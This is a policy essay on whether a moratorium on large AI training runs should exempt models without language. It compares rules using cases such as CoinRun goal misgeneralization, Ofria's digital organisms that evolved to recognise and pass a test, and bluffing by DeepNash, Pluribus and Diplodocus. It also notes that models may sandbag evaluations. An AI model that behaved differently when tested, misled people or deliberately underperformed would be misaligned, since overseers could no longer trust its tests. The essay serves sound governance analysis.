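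AdA failed at some tasks that people could do. One required using an object as a tool to push another, which almost never came up in training. So its flexibility depends on what the simulated world contains. But AdA performed better when the model or its pool of tasks was larger, which gives developers a reason to scale up.

AdA would pass both criteria if the drafter didn't count its goal codes as natural language. It was too small to need an exemption, but an exemption could let through a much larger successor by mistake.

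### Competence at the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a finished agent can pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An inspector who relies on the reward in a developer's plan may therefore be wrong about what the agent will pursue.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles. It had learned to play well, but its goal was apparently to go right rather than to reach the coin.

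In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

To separate a wrong goal from mere malfunction, Langosco and colleagues used a formal version of the agency test. They compare two explanations of what a system does in a new setting. One is that it acts to achieve some goal *R*, and the other is that it is a device *d* with fixed responses and no goal:

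Σ P(behaviour | goal R) × P(R) > Σ P(behaviour | device d) × P(d)

If the left side is larger and the system still earns little reward, it is competently pursuing a different goal. They calculated both sides for a small grid world. For a large network, an inspector would have to use a rougher test, such as moving the coin.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to handle a coin placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an algorithm that learned to go for the coin after training only with coins on the right, with no further reward information. But somebody first has to notice that the coin is always on the right, and such a pattern is harder to spot in a simulated economy.

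### Recognising a test

A chatbot can learn what it is from the writing about AI in its training data. A program could play the board game Stratego indefinitely without learning that it is a program, that it has developers, or that a safety inspector might shut it down. So this part of situational awareness probably comes mainly from text, or from something as informative, such as video.

Telling a test from ordinary use takes much less knowledge. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. In one, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. An organism that performed certain tasks could run faster and so make more copies.

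Ofria wanted to prevent these improvements. After every mutation he paused the system, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, he deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and some evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and copied themselves faster outside it. These organisms were programs with no language at all, so they could not have learned about tests from text.

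This is test-sensitivity, a very limited form of situational awareness. The organisms responded to a particular set of inputs, much as a moth's wings may resemble bark without the moth knowing anything about birds. No individual organism learned the response, which evolved over many generations as the test killed those that lacked it. Nothing suggests that an organism could have recognised a new kind of test, or that it represented itself as being tested.

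Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. That helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time, so they could pass by luck. They no longer had to recognise the test at all. If a system does something with probability *q* on each occasion, its chance of getting through *n* tests without doing it is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If an organism has a 50% chance of passing each test, only about one in a thousand will pass ten in a row. If a dangerous behaviour appears in 1% of cases, an inspector needs about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ofria solved his problem by tracking each lineage as it ran in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

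A developer could make the same mistake with an exempt model. If it keeps discarding versions that fail a safety test and training the ones that pass, it may end up with a model that behaves well only under the conditions of that test. This can happen even if the model knows no language and the developer doesn't intend it.

### Bluffing in Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks, and the higher rank usually wins. The 10 is the strongest piece, but a weak piece called the Spy can capture it.

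DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online matches against top human players. In one match it chased the opponent's 8 with a piece whose rank the opponent didn't know, as a player with a 10 might. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10, but the piece was a Scout, with a rank of 2, and the opponent lost the Spy.

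It also bluffed the other way. From how it moved its real 10, the opponent apparently took the piece for a weak one pretending to be strong, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

DeepNash misled experienced human Stratego players, although it had trained only against copies of itself. Those copies, like anyone who plays Stratego well, had to draw conclusions from how pieces move, so DeepNash could learn to mislead people without general knowledge of human psychology.

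### Bluffing in poker

Poker shows why a program that only maximises its winnings will bluff. Suppose the pot contains *P* dollars and a player bets *B*, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. If a share *b* of such bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins *P + B* with probability *b* and otherwise loses *B*. Calling breaks even when:

b × (P + B) = (1 − b) × B, so b = B ÷ (P + 2B)

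For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, that is one bluff in every three bets. An opponent can safely fold to a player who bluffs less often, and can profit by always calling if the player bluffs more often.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presents Pluribus, a system that beat leading professionals at six-player poker. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, and at one point made a massive bluff and won. Facebook (2019), which helped develop it, says it learned by self-play with no examples or guidance on strategy.

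Libratus, an earlier program by the same two researchers, bluffed in ways that people had avoided. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that it sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, and that experts with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering what to do. By the formula above, just under half of such bets should be bluffs.

### Jays and ravens

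Animals that have no language also mislead each other, and biologists have argued for decades about how to interpret this. Some birds in the crow family hide food and steal from each other's stores. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton at the University of Cambridge let western scrub-jays hide food either alone or in front of another jay. Jays that had been watched moved much of their food to new places once they were alone, but only if they had stolen food before. This suggested that they used their own experience of stealing to predict what the other bird would do.

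Ravens may even deceive one another. In a 2004 study, a low-ranking raven that kept losing food to a dominant one began opening empty boxes. When the dominant bird came over to look, the low-ranking one hurried back to the full boxes.

The scrub-jay results may have simpler explanations. In 2012 Dutch researchers wrote a computer simulation in which birds moved their food only because another bird's presence stressed them, and it reproduced many of those results. Clayton's group responded with an experiment in which stress didn't explain the birds' behaviour. In 2021 the same group reported little evidence that a related species, the Eurasian jay, adjusts how it hides food according to what a rival can see or wants.

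The most useful experiment for judging AI put ravens in an unfamiliar situation. In 2016 researchers taught ravens to look through a peephole in a wall. Later the birds hid food while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven behind the wall. When the peephole was open, they guarded their food as if another raven was watching, but they didn't when it was closed. They couldn't see another bird, so they weren't just reacting to its gaze.

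### Deception, or a policy that misleads?

Brown told the BBC that the bot doesn't view a bluff as dishonest and that "it's just the way to make the most money", as quoted in ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred*. The DeepNash paper is similarly careful, and says it uses words like "deception" because a human observer naturally would. DeepNash doesn't search ahead or have an explicit model of its opponent.

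The poker formula supports him in another way. An opponent who knows that one bet in three is a bluff believes something true. A well-balanced bluff leaves the opponent uncertain rather than causing a false belief. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* likewise describes Pluribus as focused on being unpredictable.

Much simpler systems can mislead too. Lehman and colleagues describe small evolved robots that could switch on a blue light. After some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside poison. They probably did this without any theory of what their rivals believed.

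The opposing argument is that the definition doesn't require a program to regard itself as dishonest. DeepNash's opponents lost pieces because its moves led them to believe something false. Training had made those moves likely because similar moves had won games by misleading opponents. Opponents' false beliefs are therefore part of the reason for the behaviour, even if the network doesn't represent them during the game.

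DeepNash might still represent what its opponent thinks a piece is. The Sokoban network had no built-in planner either, but it turned out to contain plans. A researcher could test DeepNash with the same method, by looking for numbers in the network that stand for the opponent's belief, changing them, and checking whether the bluff stops. Nobody seems to have tried this.

A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, comes closer to choosing a bluff for its effects. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also learned by self-play and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, but not what the opponent believes. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many of these predictions, plays out its options under each one and favours those that end well. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the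 most successful Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

A clearer case of misplaced trust comes from Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. In 2022 Meta built Diplodocus to play a version of the game that forbids players to communicate. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related system, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which Diplodocus repeatedly made moves that supported his units but had no tactical use. He took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched "a crippling attack". This is one player's account of one game, and Diplodocus's training drew heavily on human play, so it may have copied the tactic from people.

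Within their games, these programs meet the behavioural definition at least sometimes. None has faced an equivalent of the raven's peephole, so it's unclear whether they would find a new way to mislead if the familiar ones stopped working.

### Beyond the game

DeepNash can only move Stratego pieces, so it cannot lie to an inspector. Nobody has shown that a program trained to bluff in one game will bluff in an unrelated one. AdA would be a better candidate for this, but its two-player tasks were fully cooperative, so they did not reward misleading anyone.

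The training method is easier to apply to other problems than the trained program is. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for a smaller version of Stratego, a cooperative card game and a Chinese team card game, and matched or beat the best existing results in all of them. They think the approach is now practical for many strategic problems, provided someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. No such simulator exists for office politics or a safety inspection, though markets and some military problems may be easier to simulate. Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* reports that Sandholm had founded two companies to apply his laboratory's strategic-reasoning technology, one to fields including business and medicine and the other to defence and intelligence.

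A system can also affect things outside its game without knowing that they exist. Lehman and colleagues give another example, from a 1997 AI class whose students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student's evolved neural network began to win by choosing squares an enormous distance away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network had found a winning move without any concept of memory or of a program.

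An agent with no knowledge of computers could find a flaw like this only by chance during training. It couldn't read a security manual and work out an attack in advance, an ability that helps make language-trained agents more dangerous today. But training can involve billions of attempts, so the agent could find even a hard-to-find flaw if its actions can reach it.

### The variable both criteria leave out

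Both criteria depend on a model's data or its outputs, not on what the developer trained it to do. That omission can matter a lot, as a weather model and a balloon controller show.

GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned from an archive of past weather called ERA5. Training reduced the error between its forecast and what the weather did next:

loss = average of (forecast − actual weather)²

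In 2020 Google researchers described a network that steers high-altitude balloons. A balloon can only rise, sink or stay level, so the network has to find a height where the wind blows the right way. The researchers trained it in simulated winds based on the same archive, and rewarded it for keeping the balloon near a station on the ground.

GraphCast is trained to match weather records, which its forecasts do not affect. Late in training it makes up to 12 forecasts in a row, each based on the one before, so an early forecast does affect its later inputs. But training still favours only forecasts that match the records, whatever weather they show. By contrast, when the controller makes the balloon rise, the balloon meets a different wind and ends up somewhere else, and training favours whatever keeps it near the station. If someone moves the station, the controller steers towards the new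 location. GraphCast's forecast stays the same wherever anyone wants a balloon to go. By the behavioural test, the controller therefore has a little agency and GraphCast has none.

| System | Trained to | What its outputs change during training |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Match weather records | The input to its next forecast, but not the weather it has to match |
| Largest ESM3 after post-training | Fill in proteins, then favour designs that score well | The score of that design |
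| Balloon controller | Stay near a station | Where the balloon goes and which winds it meets |
| AdA | Reach goals in a simulated world | The objects around it and what it sees next |
| DeepNash | Win | The board and the opponent's next move |

All five systems would pass both criteria, even at a thousand times their present size, if the drafter allowed ESM3's keywords and AdA's goal codes.

The table puts ESM3 between the forecaster and the agents. Its developers tuned it towards high scores, but each design received a single score, which ended the exercise. Training never required ESM3 to accept a worse result now for a better one later, so it put much less pressure on the model to learn to plan.

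A system can pursue goals even if its model was trained only to predict, without any reward. A developer can build such a system by putting the predictor inside a search program, as researchers did when they used V-JEPA 2 to control a robot arm. A predictor can also learn goal-directed behaviour by imitation if its data records the decisions of people or other agents. A pure predictor trained on a million recorded Stratego games would learn to bluff, whereas one trained on a weather archive would have no decisions to imitate.

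## Which wording of the exemption makes the fewest errors?

An exemption for every model without language would cover game-playing agents of any size, even though their developers train them to pursue goals. Drafters can narrow the exemption with clauses about the training method and the starting weights, but each clause may also bar some harmless science. They can compare wordings by applying each one to the same models and counting the errors.

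### Five rules

Each of these rules would let a developer exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP:

1. Data rule: a model is exempt if the data for its training run contains no natural language.
2. Output rule: a model is exempt if its possible outputs include no words, in text or speech.
3. Combined rule: a model is exempt if it passes both the data rule and the output rule.
4. Extended rule: a model is exempt if it passes the combined rule, descends only from models that would also qualify, learns only by predicting recorded data, and takes at most 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
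5. Case-by-case rule: a model is exempt if a technical body decides that it is safe.

The data rule covers only the run's own data because that is what a developer gives an inspector. The output rule depends on the model's vocabulary, which an inspector can read before training. The ceiling of 10²⁵ is arbitrary.

### Eight models

Suppose each model below takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it needs an exemption but stays under the ceiling. "Dangerous" means that the model could escape human control or help someone build an AI that does. Biological weapons would need a separate law.

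- The weather forecaster learns to match weather records. It is harmless because it learns about nothing else.
- The protein model learns from sequences, structures and keywords like ESM3's. It is harmless for the same reason.
- The DNA model starts from the weights of gpt-oss-120B and trains only on DNA. It is dangerous because some of the language model's knowledge may survive, and a little more training could bring it back.
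- The general video model learns from silent web video of people, after software has removed the writing it could find. It is dangerous because it could learn a great deal about human behaviour, and connecting it to a robot or a chatbot is cheap.
- The Lean prover learns from code and mathematical English, then from rewards for correct proofs. It is dangerous because Lean is a full programming language, and a model this good at it might help to build AI.
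- The self-driving system starts from random weights and learns to imitate human drivers from vehicle cameras. It is harmless because it knows little except roads.
- The image generator learns from captioned pictures and scanned documents, and can answer a question by drawing a page of writing. It is dangerous because it is a chatbot in all but format.
- The game-playing agent is a far larger AdA, rewarded for reaching goals in a vast range of simulated tasks. It is dangerous because it could learn to pursue goals in surroundings it has never seen.

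| Model | Data rule | Output rule | Combined rule | Extended rule | Case-by-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | Right | Right | Right | Right | Probably right |
| Protein model | False prohibition | False prohibition | False prohibition | False prohibition | Probably right |
| DNA model | False exemption | False exemption | False exemption | Right | Probably right |
| General video model | False exemption | False exemption | False exemption | False exemption | Uncertain |
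| Lean prover | Right | False exemption | Right | Right | Uncertain |
| Self-driving system | False prohibition | Right | False prohibition | False prohibition | Probably right |
| Image generator | Right | False exemption | Right | Right | Probably right |
| Game-playing agent | False exemption | False exemption | False exemption | Right | Uncertain |
| **False exemptions** | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
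| **False prohibitions** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Probably 0 |

(The last column is a guess about a competent body with enough time, since a rule with no criterion doesn't determine any result.)

For these eight models, the combined rule, which adds an output test to the data test, gives the same results as the data rule alone. The output test takes almost no extra effort, though, and might expose a developer who had hidden some text in the data.

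To compare the totals, let *k* be the number of false prohibitions that would be as bad as one false exemption:

cost = false prohibitions + k × false exemptions

The extended rule costs 2 + k, which beats the data rule's 2 + 3k for any positive *k*. It also beats the output rule's 1 + 5k unless a false exemption is less than a quarter as bad as a false prohibition. If the technical body wrongly exempts each of the three uncertain models with probability *p* and makes no other mistakes, its expected cost is 3pk. That is lower than the extended rule's cost when:

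p < 1/3 + 2/(3k)

With *k* = 10, the body does better if it gets the uncertain models right more than 60% of the time. That is a fairly low threshold, but the calculation assumes that the body never errs on the easier models. These eight models are also hard cases, so the error counts don't predict how often a rule would fail on real applications.

### The disputed marks

Someone could call the protein model's keywords labels instead of language, and then the first three rules would exempt it. The extended rule would also forbid the tuning that made ESM3 much better at hard designs, because the rule allows only prediction. A drafter could permit tuning in which each output gets one score and the exercise then ends. But a Lean proof also gets one score and can contain a long plan, so the clause would have to name proteins.

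The DNA model might be harmless if its long training on DNA erased what it had learned of English. Even then, barring it would hinder developers little, because they can start from random weights instead.

The mark for the video model depends largely on whether LeCun is right that video can lead to general AI. If he is wrong, exempting the model may be correct. A strict inspector might also bar the model under the data rule after finding a subtitle that the software had missed, but the developer could delete that clip and apply again. If the extended rule wrongly exempts a general video model, the error would spread, because a company could build a driving simulator or a robot controller on the model's weights and truthfully say that the new system descends only from exempt models.

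The Lean prover may be good only at proofs. If so, the data rule wrongly prohibits it, and the output rule is right to exempt it. Even then, a drafter who excludes code from the exemption should probably bar the prover.

The extended rule would bar an image generator that only copies words from the user's prompt and a very large program that only plays Stratego, though both would be harmless. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the European guidelines exclude gaming models only if they lack general capabilities. A giant AdA would probably fail that condition, but no inspector could apply it before training.

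The ranking depends on these judgments. If the video model, the Lean prover, the image generator and the game-playing agent are all harmless, the output rule makes only one false prohibition and one false exemption, while the extended rule makes five false prohibitions and no false exemptions. By the same formula, the output rule is then better for any *k* below 4. It is a sensible choice almost exclusively for people who think that an AI has to talk to be dangerous.

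### What makes a proxy useful

All the fixed rules use something an inspector can check as a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds direct attention to what regulators can measure, even where they can't fully measure the risk. For example, software can count the words in a dataset, but that count doesn't show what a model will learn about people.

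Heim and Koessler list six features that make training computation a useful threshold: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to get around, is known before training, is open to outside checks, and rises with the developer's budget. They consider it hard to get around because using less computation generally produces a weaker model, so a developer who evades the limit this way loses some of the ability it is meant to restrict.

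The output rule has no such protection, because a developer can remove the words from a model's vocabulary without removing anything the model has learned. The data rule is much better, since removing language from the training data also removes most of what the model could have learned about people and computers. Its weak point is the starting weights, so the lineage clause matters a great deal.

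The data rule is weaker than a computation limit on some of the other features. An inspector has to examine the training data to check compliance, and a rich company can leave language out of that data as easily as a poor one. In a rough ranking, Heim and Koessler rate computation "high" for ease of measurement and the amount and quality of training data "medium", but they don't rate the kind of data.

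They also argue that a crude proxy should have light and provisional consequences, so they want a computation threshold only to start an investigation. An exemption would use a crude proxy to end the investigation, so exempt runs should stay under supervision. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body request copies of a model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. This could catch some false exemptions, but it couldn't prove a model safe. Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, and that developers or models may underperform on purpose.

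### Allowed data or forbidden data?

The data rule forbids natural language and allows everything else, including kinds of data nobody has thought of yet. An allowed list would forbid everything except the kinds of data it names. Scher and colleagues give a precedent in their discussion of restricted research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on manufacturing atomic weapons secret by default, except what a commission decided was safe to publish.

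Replacing the ban on language with a list of allowed training data would correct all three of the extended rule's errors in the table. The list could include protein data with a closed set of keywords, and vehicle recordings with any words that appear on the road. It would exclude general video.

Both kinds of list will probably have gaps, which create false exemptions in a forbidden list and false prohibitions in an allowed list. The technical body can correct a false prohibition by adding an entry, but work in a new science has to wait until it does. For example, a team with recordings from a new kind of telescope couldn't start a very large run until someone had added those recordings to the list, even if they contained only stars.

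The entries also have to be narrow. An entry for "biological data" would admit brain recordings matched to people's choices, whereas "amino-acid sequences from this database, with the header lines deleted" would not. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission considered a precise list of characteristics for general-purpose models unfeasible and left "significant generality" undefined. Listing safe data is easier than defining generality, because a list can be useful without covering every safe case.

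### A little language or none?

A ban on all language in the training data would be easy to state but hard to meet. One stray caption could disqualify a run that had already cost millions of dollars. A drafter might therefore allow a small share, such as 1% of all tokens.

If the exemption limits language to a percentage of the training data, it allows more language as the dataset grows, so a developer could include more English by adding more protein sequences. For the largest ESM3 model, 1% would be 18 billion tokens, or roughly 13.5 billion words. Reading them would take about 300 years at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day.

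A fixed limit is better. A limit of a million words, about ten novels, would allow stray captions in a dataset of any size, though this number is a guess because nobody has established a safe amount. The limit should count every repetition, or the developer could train the model on the same million words a thousand times. It should also count words instead of tokens, because developers choose how to divide text into tokens.

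### A presumption or a fixed rule?

Under a rebuttable presumption, the result of a test stands unless someone proves it wrong. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is less capable or safe for other reasons. If the Commission rejects those arguments, the extra duties apply from when the model reached the threshold.

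Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an early Commission working paper would have presumed a model to be general-purpose if it took 10²² FLOP to train and could generate text or images. The final version raised the figure to 10²³ FLOP and made the test only indicative.

Heim and Koessler approve of letting developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk, because computation is a crude measure of risk. This would work less well in a moratorium. A European developer can support its case with tests of an existing model, but a developer seeking permission to train one has only a plan. A wrong decision would also be much harder to reverse.

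The kind of error depends on who may rebut the presumption. If developers can rebut it to get an exemption, every company with good lawyers will try, and some will succeed with dangerous models. If only inspectors can rebut it, by showing that a model that passes the test is still dangerous, most errors will be bans on harmless models. Developers of a harmless model could still ask the technical body to change the public list, and the change would apply to everyone.

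### When someone changes the model

An exemption should end when someone trains the model on forbidden data, merges it with a language model or connects it to one through an adapter. Existing rules on modification are mostly based on how much computation the change took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation.

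For the largest ESM3, a third of the original training compute is about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on some 600 billion tokens of English. By the usual rule of thumb, that is nearly a third of the data needed to train a language model of its size. Neither this threshold nor the lower one that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend suits an exemption, because the danger comes from the new kind of data. Any training on language beyond the fixed allowance should end the exemption, however little computation it takes.

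Ending an exemption has no effect, though, if the weights are already public. Anyone who downloads them can train the model to use language in a run too small to be monitored, or connect it to a chatbot without any training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing training thresholds it reviews creates any duty about how people run a finished model. The exemption would therefore have to require that the weights stay in a monitored facility, where outside scientists could send requests.

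Barring the publication of model weights would hurt biology, where researchers often publish them. It would also conflict with European practice, which relaxes some duties for developers who release a model openly, unless the model poses systemic risk. A drafter could allow publication for small models, since they don't need an exemption.

### The case for a crude rule

A crude rule is easy to apply consistently. If the only question is whether a dataset contains English text, inspectors from the US and China can run the same program and will rarely disagree about the result. Scientists can also work out whether they qualify before they spend years planning a project.

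This matters more in a treaty between rivals than in ordinary regulation. Scher and colleagues note that arms-control agreements often use numbers because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 149-kiloton bomb is hardly safer than a 151-kiloton one, but both governments knew what they had agreed to. A test of whether an AI is "safe" or "narrow" would give each side a reason to suspect the other of cheating whenever they disagreed about how to apply it.

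The main objection is that developers will design their models to pass. They can do this with any published rule, so it matters whether passing requires a model to lack the dangerous ability. A fixed rule also goes out of date. If someone discovered that protein data taught models to plan, the extended rule would still exempt protein models until the parties amended it.

### The case for discretion

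A technical body could respond to that discovery the same week. It could also recognize what is wrong with the general video model, which passes all four fixed rules. California's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. In his view, a central question was whether to regulate by the cost and amount of computation or by a system's actual risks.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules with broad principles for regulating advanced AI in general. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour to require, but they cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising companies closely, and moving towards rules as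 regulators learn more.

Some of their stated assumptions fit an exemption badly. They assume that AI companies can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is less true of a university laboratory or a national weather service. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Those problems may be tolerable when regulators closely supervise existing companies. But a body that grants exemptions would depend on applicants to explain why their own models are safe, which would make it easy for the industry to capture its regulator.

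The draft agreement has some protection against capture, because the United States and China can each veto a decision and the Executive Council can recall the Director-General. This protection works only while the two governments disagree. If each favoured a company with a large video model, they could approve both models.

The body could also have too much to do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed computation threshold will catch more models every year, and that the yearly increase will grow. Heim and Koessler's cost estimates imply that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $700,000 in rented computing, and they cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. A moratorium that controlled the supply of chips would slow this growth, but many laboratories could still afford a run of that size and apply for an exemption.

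An overloaded body makes false prohibitions if unanswered applications count as refused, and false exemptions if they count as approved. In the second case, a company could get a dangerous model through by applying when the inspectors were busiest.

### A narrow rule with a veto

An exemption should probably begin with a narrow rule and relax it slowly, which reverses the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend. They would begin with broad principles because nobody understands the risks well, but under a moratorium that ignorance is a reason to start with a narrow rule. The technical body could keep the power to refuse a model that passes the rule, but not to admit one that fails it.

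A dangerous model would then have to get past both the extended rule and the body. The rule lets through one of the five dangerous models in the table. If the body wrongly approved one dangerous model in three, and its mistakes were unrelated to the rule's, one in fifteen would pass both. The true figure would be higher, because a model that looks harmless on paper is likely to pass both.

The exemption could read:

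> A developer may train a model with up to 10²⁵ FLOP if all its training data is of a kind on the public list, the model starts from random weights or from an exempt model, it learns only by predicting recorded data, its weights stay in a monitored facility, and the technical body has not refused.

With the list described above, this wording would exempt the weather forecaster, the protein model and the self-driving system, and bar the other five. That isn't strong evidence for the wording, since anyone can write a list that fits eight known examples. Biologists also couldn't tune their largest protein models unless the drafter added an exception. The self-driving system is the most likely to be exempted wrongly, because millions of hours of road video show a lot of human behaviour, and nobody knows what a model trained on it with 10²⁵ FLOP would learn.
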